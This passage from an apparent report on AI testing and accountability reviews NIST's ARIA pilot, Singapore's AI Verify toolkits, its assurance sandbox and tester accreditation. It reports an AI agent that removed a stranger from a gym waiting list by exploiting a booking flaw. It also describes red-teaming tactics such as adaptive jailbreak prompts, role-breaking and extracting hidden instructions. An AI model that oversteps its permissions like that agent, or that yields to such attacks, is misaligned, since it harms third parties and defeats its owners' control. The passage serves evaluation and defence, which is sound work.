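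Some of the measurements also look doubtful. For "low-value information" in the field, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three different products doing three different tasks are unlikely to score so alike, so the item probably reflects the annotators or the scale more than the applications. NIST also chose which questions would count towards the index after testing ended. It plans to make that choice when designing later evaluations, which would reduce suspicion that the results influenced it. According to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot covered only validity and reliability, one of ten dimensions planned for the index.

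### How far the field was from ordinary use

NIST's orientation slides fairly described the field testing conditions as "simulated real-world conditions". NIST asked testers to imagine they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. They typed into a test interface, knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and had no real need for the plans. NIST also asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but left the answer out of its index. That answer recorded an intention at most.

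ARIA's field level was therefore closer to an application test with human testers than to real-world testing. It could reveal confusing or incomplete answers, but it could not show whether someone with an allergy became ill. It also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the testers would have planned better meals with a cookbook.

### The case for watching people use the system

Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at its launch, later argued for this kind of testing in general in *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), written with 19 co-authors. *Reality Check* distinguishes an AI system's first-order effects, its immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term outcomes that may follow from its use. For example, the accuracy of a summary is a first-order matter, while whether an AI assistant improves the quality of someone's work is a second-order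 matter that depends partly on what the person does with the output.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, mostly pair single questions with single answers. They don't test whether a person would trust a wrong answer or ignore a right one. For example, running the hospital's triage tool on more past cases would not show whether nurses had stopped checking its rankings.

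Schwartz and colleagues therefore want randomised, blinded field tests in which people use a system over days or weeks and researchers study both the users' behaviour and the system's outputs. Field tests also have a practical advantage over benchmarks, because a developer can train a model on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, but can hardly anticipate what thousands of strangers will type. Those strangers' prompts may give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

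ARIA's pilot used little of this design, so its weaknesses are not strong evidence against the proposal, but it does not show that the proposal works either. Some of the proposal's advocates have a professional interest in it. Rumman Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, which ran the pilot's red teaming, and a company of the same name that builds infrastructure for such evaluations. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, cites the coding agent Devin, which had impressive benchmark results but performed unevenly in hands-on trials. Much stronger coding agents have appeared since, though a benchmark can mislead about those too.

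Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) favour testing in real settings, but they grant in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that benchmarks are consistent, reproducible and comparable across models. Field tests are weaker in all three respects. Each tester writes different prompts, so no two applications face the same conversation, and repeating the test a year later would involve other people.

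They also take time and money. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people often see this work as "slow and resource-intensive", and that surveys and ethnographies cost more than using existing data. ARIA's red teaming ended in October 2024, and the report appeared in November 2025. Some of that delay surely came from inventing a new index, but thirteen months is a long time when a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

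Larger samples and random assignment of testers to applications would make field results easier to compare, but they would also raise the cost further, which is a strong reason to use field tests selectively. A hospital choosing among ten triage tools could narrow the list with benchmarks and pay for a field study of the last two. Jabbour and colleagues also describe a cheaper intermediate step, the shadowing study, in which evaluators see a system's output but nobody acts on it. The hospital could run a tool for a month while its nurses triage patients as usual, without seeing the tool's rankings. It would learn how the tool ranks real patients without endangering them, but not how nurses would respond to the rankings.

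### No pass mark, and no second round so far

The meal planner's score of 6.30 did not require anyone to act. NIST set no thresholds for its measurements, according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024). The programme's lead told AFCEA, an association for military and intelligence technology, that ARIA was "not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes". The published scores identify the applications only as A, B and C, so a customer cannot use them to question a supplier.

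This was a reasonable choice for a research pilot, since companies are more likely to volunteer a product when a bad score cannot hurt them. ARIA was therefore never meant to provide the forum that Bovens's definition requires. A buyer could provide that forum by writing an ARIA-style test and a maximum score into a contract, but would first need an index with known uncertainty.

The programme's lead had expected more scenarios and evaluations in spring 2025. But in June 2026, NIST's resource page *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* still listed only material from the pilot and a November 2024 workshop. NIST has since turned to helping others run their own tests. According to UMBC (2026), it sought comments in August 2026 on the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own risks and objectives. On 18 September, NIST published a planning manual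 for ARIA-style evaluations.

NIST's new testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, is closer to benchmarking than ARIA is. Announced in July 2026, it grades models on data that NIST provides exclusively for the purpose, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. Exclusive data make it harder for a developer to train on the test, which addresses one of the complaints in *Reality Check*, but not the complaint about missing users.

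## Singapore's AI Verify framework and toolkit

Singapore's government has given companies a checklist and software for examining their own applications, whereas NIST used ARIA to test other organisations' applications. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, launched AI Verify with the Personal Data Protection Commission on 25 May 2022. They released it as a "minimum viable product", an early version meant to attract feedback. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies the agencies consulted.

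In 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools with outside programmers, and the code became public on GitHub on 7 June that year. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes it as a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, so the tools are still tied to the government. The foundation has more than 200 members, but that number does not measure how many companies have tested a product with AI Verify.

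The AI Verify Foundation's early leaflet, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, said that the toolkit could not test generative AI. The current framework, released on 29 May 2025, covers both generative AI and what the foundation calls traditional AI, such as a model that sorts loan applications.

### From a principle to a document

The framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Under each principle, the AI Verify Foundation lists the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes for achieving them, and the evidence that would show it had carried out each process. For every process, the company ticks Yes, No or N/A and can add an explanation.

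The fairness principle is that AI should not discriminate against people in unintended and inappropriate ways. For a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, one outcome under this principle is that the bank has defined "sensitive features" in line with the law and its own values. The process is to identify those features, such as race, gender or religion, and the groups that each one privileges or disadvantages. The evidence is an internal document that records the choice. The bank could tick Yes on the basis of a two-page memo naming race and gender, even if the memo omitted nationality, which is one of the foundation's own examples. Only someone who read the memo would notice the omission.

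Some of the checks concern real-world testing. Under robustness, the foundation recommends evaluating a system in "real-world scenarios" to find problems that controlled tests miss. It suggests that companies set up alerts for poor performance, pause the system if that is safe, and re-examine the decisions it made in the meantime. If the triage company from the earlier example did all this, the hospital's safety board would have a good deal of evidence to use. But the checklist records only that the company has such a process, and the results stay in the company's files. The framework also sets no performance threshold for alerts.

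Accountability is one of the 11 principles, but the foundation defines it more narrowly than Bovens does, as clear internal mechanisms for management to oversee AI. An internal committee that can question the company's engineers doesn't give the injured patient's family anyone who can question the company. A few checks concern people outside the company, including one on ways for them to report harm and one on recourse, but a company can answer No to either and still complete the checklist.

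### Running the model

A process check records what a company says it does and which documents it holds. In a technical test, the company runs its model on data and measures the result. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, which are three of the framework's 11 principles. A company with a traditional model relies on documents for the other eight.

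The robustness tests compare a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on deliberately altered data, such as blurred images or tables with figures adjusted to mislead the model. The explainability tests estimate how much each input contributes to the predictions. One method uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory. They might show that postcode strongly affects the bank's decisions, but the bank would have to judge whether it should. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups.

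The company loads a model file and a test dataset, and the software examines only the model's inputs and outputs. It works on models that use tables or images. This test is a model evaluation as defined earlier, although a simple loan classifier may largely determine the lending decision.

### A loan model that is fair and unfair

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each of two groups. The bank knows who repaid. All the numbers here are invented.

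| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 360 | 225 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 40 | 25 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 80 | 200 |

Among people who repaid, the model approves 360 of 400 in Group A and 225 of 250 in Group B, which is 90% in both. Among people who defaulted, it approves 20 of 100 in Group A and 50 of 250 in Group B, which is 20% in both. Because both rates match across the groups, the model is fair by a standard called equalised odds, one of several in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

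However, the model approves 76% of Group A and only 55% of Group B. The ratio of these rates, which IMDA calls disparate impact, is 55/76, or 0.72. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias and deserves investigation. The rule was written for hiring and does not bind a bank in Singapore, but the model looks unfair by that measure.

A third measure is the share of approved applicants who repay. Let p be the share of a group that repays, t the approval rate among those who repay and f the approval rate among those who default. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

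p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 for both groups, this comes to 95% for Group A, where p is 0.8, and 82% for Group B, where p is 0.5. If the model approves some people who default and the groups repay at different rates, equal values of t and f must give unequal results here. Further testing would not remove the conflict, so someone has to choose a measure.

Under the framework, the system's owner chooses which measure to use. IMDA advises owners to consider how people will use the output. In its hiring example, it suggests comparing approval rates among good candidates if a person reviews the recommendations, and comparing how reliable the approvals are if nobody does. By analogy, the bank's model does well if loan officers check its approvals and badly if the loans are paid out automatically.

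The bank's report could truthfully show no gap between the groups or a ratio of 0.72, depending on the measure, and it would not state whether the model had passed or failed. The finding of no gap is also imprecise. With 400 and 250 people who repaid, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their approval rates runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. The bank can know whether someone repaid only if it lent them money, so the test cannot show how the model treats the kinds of people the bank used to turn away. IMDA makes the related point that matching past outcomes does not establish whether those outcomes were fair.

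Under one fairness check, the bank should hold a document explaining how it selected its fairness measure, which helps an outsider. A regulator who obtained the document could ask why the bank preferred equalised odds, and whether it chose that measure before or after seeing the results.

### Project Moonshot

Applications built on large language models need different tests because their output is free text. IMDA released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for such tests, as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines benchmarks with red teaming by people or software. Developers can connect it to a commercial model or, with a little programming, to a finished application, so they can use it to test applications as well as evaluate models.

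AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through an example in which the user selects a test for data disclosure, chooses how many prompts to send, and connects a second language model to judge the answers. The software then produces a report with a grade from A to E. The grade is easy to read, but someone still has to decide which grades are too low to pass. The grade also depends on the judge, and IMDA warns that language models used as judges can be inconsistent between runs and can favour longer answers. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample.

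### The Starter Kit and its five risks

The Starter Kit is the written guidance that goes with Moonshot. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after a public consultation that drew comments from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and covers testing before release. The table summarises the tests it recommends for an application's output.

| Risk | Recommended tests |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare answers with expected answers or source documents; ask about subjects outside the application's field |
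| Bias in decision-making | Compare error rates between groups; change one personal detail and see whether the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | Send malicious, borderline and harmless requests; count harmful answers and needless refusals |
| Data leakage | Try to extract sensitive data; count leaks and needless refusals |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attack through the user's message, and through other material that the application reads |

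Counting needless refusals matters because an application that refuses almost everything would otherwise look very safe. The bias tests also involve more than swapping "male" for "female" on a CV. Testers should vary indirect clues too, such as "completed National Service", which in Singapore suggests that an applicant is a male citizen.

IMDA also recommends testing the parts of an application separately, such as its filters or document search. An application can retrieve the wrong documents and still give a correct answer, so testing only the answer would miss the fault.

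One of IMDA's examples is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice. IMDA identifies inaccuracy as a risk in both tasks, and bias as a risk in triage, since the chatbot might systematically recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage and hostile prompts could matter less because only staff use the chatbot. Prioritising risks in this way is a sensible use of a limited testing budget. The Starter Kit also mentions pilots with early users, but its detailed guidance covers benchmarks and red teaming, which would not show how nurses respond to the advice.

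Moonshot does not yet fully match the guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the guide to running these tests, lists four risks and omits bias in decision-making. IMDA does not recommend a common benchmark for bias either, reasoning that each use has its own definition of fairness. It refers developers of language-model applications to the fairness tests in the older toolkit.

### How many prompts, and how many failures

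As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, 50 prompts without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, and 200 lower that limit to about 1.5%. A triage tool within either limit could still miss many emergencies, though IMDA does advise more testing where the stakes are higher.

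Its guidance on rare failures appears to contain an error. A footnote gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula behind the rule of three, 10,000 independent prompts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure at that rate, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A developer who relied on the footnote would be far too confident in a test that found no failures.

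IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, since acceptable error rates differ between, for example, a poetry generator and a medical chatbot. It advises setting the mark before testing, to avoid "moving goalposts". After testing, the organisation may raise the mark, or lower it with a proper justification, such as a later safeguard that would catch the errors. A buyer would need to see both the original and revised marks to judge the justification.

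Litmus, a testing service built by the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe answers for government applications. An application could give 80 unsafe answers to the full set and still reach the threshold. IMDA defends the figure by arguing that most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack. Agencies can adjust the threshold, and a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

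### Who sees the answers

AI Verify is voluntary and allows either self-assessment or independent assessment, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes. A company that tests itself pays for the work, supplies the data, and decides whether the scores are acceptable. Moonshot runs on the company's own systems, and the AI Verify Foundation (2024) advertises local control over testing and the sharing of reports as an advantage. This control protects trade secrets and personal data, but it also lets a company keep an embarrassing report private. AI Verify does not require a company to repair or withdraw a product that performs poorly in testing.

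Self-assessment can still improve a product. CREX, a start-up whose software prepares carbon reports for hotels, evaluated its platform with guidance from IMDA and Deloitte. It identified incorrect emissions figures as its main risk, and it also prepared for people who might try to prompt the system into reporting zero emissions. According to IMDA, CREX now includes systematic risk assessment and testing in its development cycle. A hotel's auditor would still depend on what CREX chose to disclose.

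The foundation also intends the framework for external auditors. They could inspect the documents behind each "Yes" answer, and a buyer could require this inspection in a contract. Singapore separately runs a programme in which specialist firms test live applications. Without an arrangement like these, a completed AI Verify report contains material a forum could use, but the forum has no power to obtain it, and a company could use the report for audit-washing.

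### The case for a common format

AI Verify's supporters can reply that shared questions are useful even without sanctions. If a company ticks Yes beside a named process and names the document that supports its answer, an auditor can check the claim, which isn't possible when a company just calls its product "responsible". A hospital with checklists from three suppliers can also quickly see if one of them has no process for telling users about incidents. The foundation has mapped the framework to other guidance, including NIST's risk framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, so a company may be able to reuse the same evidence.

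Test results are harder to compare than checklists. Two banks could both report that their models are fair while using different measures, and two Moonshot grades could come from different judges and different numbers of prompts. The checklists also vary by version. The toolkit's documentation refers to 85 criteria, while the checks on the framework's current web page add up to 106.

Standards could narrow these differences. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced on 20 April that Singapore had put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. They said that it built on AI Verify and the Starter Kit and would make results more reproducible and comparable. MLCommons, the consortium behind one of Moonshot's safety benchmarks, was already contributing to the project in 2025. In June 2026 ISO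 listed it as an approved work item with a working group draft, so companies cannot yet claim to follow a finished standard.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, describes current testing methods as fragmented and reports that model developers want them standardised. The proposed standard is meant to cover how testers choose what to test, interpret the results and record their work, but it will not directly set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. A buyer could therefore receive two reports that both follow the standard, one based on 50 prompts and the other on 5,000.

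## Outside testers on working applications: Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 outside firms that specialise in testing. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. On 7 July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which a test can take up to three months.

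By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total includes the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The newer ones include a hiring agent, a chatbot that offers children emotional support, and one that advises junior doctors on diagnosis and medication doses.

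The pilot's rules, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. The tester had to examine the whole application; scoring the underlying model or reviewing company documents was not enough. The application also had to be live or about to go live. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them as beta versions or with a limited group of users. Most served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a "human in the loop", someone involved in checking or acting on the output.

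### What the testers tested, and with what

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and its tester then examined some of them. Deployers were most often concerned about inaccurate or incomplete output (15 of the 17 applications), followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use (nine each). The choices reflected the setting. For example, a company that screens job candidates worried about bias because recruitment laws in many places forbid it, while the supplier of a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but a good result covers only the risks that the deployer chose to have tested.

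Testers drew their test cases from four kinds of source, and many combined several.

| Source of test cases | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users and unusual situations | 10 | Varied passenger conversations for an airport chatbot |
| Data specific to one application | 9 | Past patient records for a hospital's report summariser |
| Red teaming | 7 | Attempts to extract trade secrets from a manufacturer's internal chatbot |
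| Standard benchmarks | 5 | General content-safety prompts for a public health chatbot |

Benchmarks came last because they contain no questions about a particular organisation's business. A bank that wants to know whether its internal chatbot quotes the staff manual correctly needs questions about that manual, and no public test set has them. Testers still used benchmarks for faults that are similar in any product, such as toxic language or insecure code. Singapore AISI also regards benchmarks as a possible starting point for testing a system.

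Of the 17 pilot participants, 13 named creating custom test cases as a challenge. Custom test cases also make results difficult to compare, because each application is tested on different questions.

### Deciding whether an answer is good

A person or a program has to judge each of a chatbot's free-text answers. Testers used a language model as a judge for 13 or 14 of the applications and human reviewers for about as many (the AI Verify Foundation gives slightly different counts in its text and its table). Many used both, with people checking a sample of the automated judgements.

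Measures that sound alike can give different results. A "faithfulness" score may count the statements that the source documents support, or those that the documents do not contradict. If a chatbot tells a customer that a branch opens on Sundays, and the documents do not mention Sundays, the statement counts as faithful only under the second definition.

An application can also score well on a general measure despite making a critical error. Changi General Hospital has an application that extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends a schedule for follow-up examinations. A standard measure of summary quality may weight all facts equally. It would then give 90% to a colonoscopy summary with nine facts right and the number of polyps wrong, although that error can make the rest of the summary worthless.

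SoftServe, the hospital's tester, therefore added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with a medical expert's list, and it used ordinary code to work out what the clinical guidelines recommended given those facts. If the final advice was wrong, the checks could help show whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. A hospital board could use that evidence to decide what its supplier must explain.

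Most of the pilot's tests were small. Testers typically ran a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### Two tests of an airport chatbot

AskMax is a chatbot on Changi Airport's website and app that answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, looks up airport information, has a language model write a reply, and checks the reply before sending it. In AI Verify Foundation's case study *AskMax*, two firms test the chatbot in very different ways.

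PRISM Eval, based in Paris, tried to make AskMax produce harmful content. Its software wrote a hostile prompt, examined the reply and refined the next attempt. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories: disinformation, social engineering, hate, illegal activities, exploitation and violence. A language model scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, full compliance with detailed harmful information. Only replies that scored 3 or more counted as failures. Anyone relying on the results would want to read some of the replies that scored 2, since that score is two-thirds of the way from complete refusal to full compliance.

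The large number of prompts is less informative about the failure rate than it seems. If PRISM Eval divided them evenly, each category had about 4,500, and by the rule of three, no failures in that many independent trials would put the failure rate below 0.07%. But these trials were not independent, because the software adapted its prompts to earlier replies. The prompts were also far more hostile than ordinary passengers' questions. PRISM Eval reported a measure better suited to its method, the average number of steps needed to obtain an undesirable answer.

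The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that there is no accepted threshold for how many steps are enough for a public-service chatbot, and the results were interpreted against internal expectations of quality. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with language models on its own leaderboard, but this is a rough guide at best because those models lack AskMax's filters and document search.

The second firm, Guardrails AI of San Francisco, simulated about 100 multi-turn customer conversations for each topic and looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. One automated judge split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's information. A second used a public model that detects toxic language, and a third classified refusals. The firm tuned the judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its staff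 reviewed a sample from every topic.

### What 100 conversations can show

The foundation describes 100 conversations per topic as "statistically robust", but whether 100 is enough depends on the claim. If none of the 100 contains an invented fact, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such conversations do. For a chatbot that handled 10,000 similar conversations a month, that could still mean up to about 300 with invented facts.

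Suppose five of the 100 contain an invented fact. The observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. The airport could tell it had a problem worth fixing, but not whether the problem affected one conversation in 50 or one in nine.

Small samples are even less able to show that a repair has worked. If the developer changed the chatbot and a new set of 100 conversations had two failures, the failure rate would seem to have fallen by more than half. But if the change had done nothing, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about 44% of the time. Running the same test on all topics would help detect a fault common to the whole chatbot, but it would not show whether the developer had fixed a fault confined to one topic.

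These calculations also assume that the judge is always right. Suppose it misses a fifth of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If the true failure rate is 3%, it will flag about

0.8 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% ≈ 4.3%

of conversations, and nearly half of those will be false alarms. Human review can correct for this, but a reader of the results needs to know how often the reviewers overruled the judge.

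In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin wrote that catching very rare failures takes 10,000 prompts. The same mistaken figure later appeared in IMDA's Starter Kit. The correct number is larger, which strengthens his broader argument that testers should search deliberately for unusual situations instead of sending prompts blindly.

### Real applications, simulated users

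AskMax is a working product used by travellers, but both firms tested copies of it with simulated users. PRISM Eval used a staging environment that reproduced the live chatbot. Guardrails AI used another copy with a snapshot of the airport's information. These were application tests, and it would be an overstatement to call them real-world testing just because the product was real.

Testing a copy keeps 27,000 hostile prompts from competing with passengers' questions, and any harmful reply reaches only the tester. The effort required was also modest. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the red teaming, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems.

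The copy leaves out real passengers. Someone rushing to a connecting flight may follow a wrong answer without checking it, or give up on a correct one that is too long. A snapshot also stays fixed during the test, so the test cannot show what happens when live information goes out of date. If the live information still listed a closed shop, AskMax might send people there, and a judge that checked replies against the same information would pass the answer.

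Testers could study applications in conditions closer to ordinary use without experimenting on anyone. The AI Verify Foundation suggests observing where users ignore or overrule an application's output. For example, a hospital could study cases where nurses changed a triage tool's ranking. Testers could not use live production data during the pilot, and the foundation notes that some applications do not keep detailed enough records for this kind of study.

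### A repair that caused other faults

Nanyang Technological University's medical school in Singapore uses a voicebot to train students. It plays a patient, and the student has to ask questions, show empathy and decide what matters. Knovel Engineering, a local consultancy, tested it for the AI Verify Foundation case study *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

Some tests checked whether the imaginary patient kept to the facts. The tester might suggest that the patient took vitamins, to see whether the voicebot would agree, or look for inconsistent answers, such as a patient saying he had quit smoking 15 years ago and later saying 20. Testers also tried to make the voicebot drop its role by announcing that the simulation was over, or by posing as a quality-control employee who needed to see the hidden instructions.

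To check consistency, Knovel put the same 29 clinical questions to the voicebot in three sessions, using a warm, a neutral and a curt tone, in both English and Chinese. The voicebot behaved the same way regardless of tone. This is a good result for bias, since Knovel was also looking for uneven treatment of users, but it is a fault in a tool for teaching empathy, because a patient should withdraw when a student shouts. The foundation treats it as a limitation in realism.

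After the first round, the school made changes and Knovel tested the voicebot again. It resisted attempts to override its instructions better than before, but updates had made its handling of two languages less stable. The AI Verify Foundation reports that fixing one issue sometimes broke something that had worked before.

If the hospital's triage tool misses infections in children and its supplier fixes that fault, retesting it only on children could miss a new error with adults. A buyer's contract would therefore have to require the supplier to repeat the whole set of tests after each significant change. That can take a lot of time. Knovel, which assessed the voicebot's outputs by hand, spent 30 days on the work, while the school spent about a week discussing requirements and improving the product.

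### Who sees the results

The voicebot case study describes findings in words, and the AskMax one explains the method in detail, but neither gives a failure rate. This follows from the terms in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), which keep test results confidential to the tester and the company whose application it tested. A regulator receives the results only if the tester or the company requests this and the regulator agrees. A regulator worried about a chatbot therefore cannot use the scheme to demand its test results, though it may have other legal powers.

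The sandbox mainly offers guidance, introductions and a place to publish a case study. It does not provide a software environment. Despite its name, it is not a regulatory sandbox in the usual sense, because no authority supervises the tests. Regulators may take part as observers, but participants can exclude them. Testing does not lead to a certificate or regulatory approval.

IMDA and the foundation don't charge for this help. The testing firm may charge the company, and IMDA was working on a subsidy for part of the fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. Companies choose their testers through commercial discussions, and the sandbox advertises itself to testers as a way to meet customers, so testers have a commercial reason to keep their clients happy.

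The terms suit the sandbox's aims, which are to make it easier for companies to adopt generative AI, gather material for future standards, and help a market for testing grow. As in NIST's pilot, companies volunteer more readily when a bad result cannot hurt them. Publishing the prompts that defeated a chatbot would also help attackers, and some testers were reluctant to reveal how their methods worked. In return for confidentiality, IMDA learned how 17 very different organisations approached testing, which it could hardly have learned in a laboratory.

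But IMDA and the foundation also did not seek access to the pilot's results, so they cannot tell from it how many applications failed, which methods found the most faults, or how often companies fixed them. This secrecy limits what people can learn from the scheme as well as its use for accountability. IMDA could ask each participant for its pass mark, whether the application met it and what changed afterwards, then publish only the totals. Companies might accept that, since the totals would not identify any product.

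Companies that take part get favourable attention whatever the tester found, because the AI Verify Foundation features participants on its website and at events. "Tested in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox" means only that a test took place and that the company described how it was done, but a customer may read it as an endorsement.

Business customers can ask for more. Five of the 17 pilot applications, including an assistant for anti-money-laundering work, came from suppliers that intended them for other companies. A bank considering that assistant could demand the full results and refuse to buy without them, which would make the bank a forum in Bovens's sense. A traveller who misses a flight because of a chatbot's mistake has no similar opportunity to demand the results.

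### Accrediting the testers

A buyer who obtains an outside test still has to decide whether the tester is competent. The Edge Singapore observed in May 2026 that companies are told to test their AI systems, but many do not know who is qualified to do it. That month the AI Verify Foundation announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. The scheme would help companies that want outsiders to find weaknesses in their products before release, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

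AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, sets out the criteria for accreditation. The foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidance such as the Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances, capacity and declared scope of business, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. That commitment may help the local industry, but it is not evidence of skill. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal, which makes sense because methods in this field date quickly.

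The listed criteria do not include independence from the client. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm, told an audience in May that accreditation would let firms prove that "there is independence". A firm with excellent technical skills may still have helped design the application it is testing, or may hope to sell the same client a larger contract. A buyer would need to ask about such ties separately.

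According to the AI Verify Foundation, an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks at the time of the test. It does not cover new kinds of risk, differences in how a system is deployed, problems that arise when it is connected to other companies' systems, or later changes to the product. In the hospital's case, that would exclude a fault in the link between the triage tool and the patient records, and anything that went wrong after the supplier's next update. The foundation adds that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the organisation buying it remains responsible for accepting the risk.

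On 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five names also appear among the testers in the 2025 pilot, with PwC Singapore listed as "PwC", so the foundation had some experience of their work. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), Ng stressed that accreditation covers specific kinds of testing. A firm accredited for red teaming chatbots may have no proven skill in testing a hiring model for bias.

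The scheme makes testing firms answer to the foundation at least once a year. A firm that is refused renewal could lose customers, since the foundation may introduce accredited firms to organisations seeking a test. However, the foundation also wants the market to grow, and dropping one of only five firms would shrink it. The foundation charges no fees, so it would lose no fee income by dropping a weak firm. The scheme places no new duty on the companies that make and use the tested applications, and they can still ignore a critical report from an accredited firm.

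### Checking how an agent reached its result

Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software. By October 2026, agents had become a much larger concern. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

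A test of the outcome alone might have passed that agent if its user got the class. IMDA's Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, announced on the same day as the first accreditations, also tells testers to examine how the agent reached the outcome. They check which tools it used, what information it accessed, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. The guidance has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

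Long tasks make the path more important. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of its steps, independently of one another. In a task of 20 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

An agent that broke its limits in nearly one task in five could still get the right result every time, so a tester who checked only results would give it a perfect score.

Checking the path depends on good records. In the pilot, four of the 17 participants had trouble because they could not trace what happened inside an application. By contrast, when Advai attacked a fact-checking service called CheckMate, it knew how each step of the agent's work passed to the next, which helped it improve its attacks. Logs would be just as useful after an accident, since the owner of the gym's booking system could see which action removed the customer and ask who had authorised the agent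 to take it.

Reviewers cannot tell from the log whether an action was permitted unless someone has written the permissions down. The instruction "Book me a class" does not mention the waiting list, so an agent's owner could argue afterwards that the agent had only followed instructions. A useful test would specify beforehand which records the agent may read and which it may change, then count any breach as a failure even if the user is satisfied.

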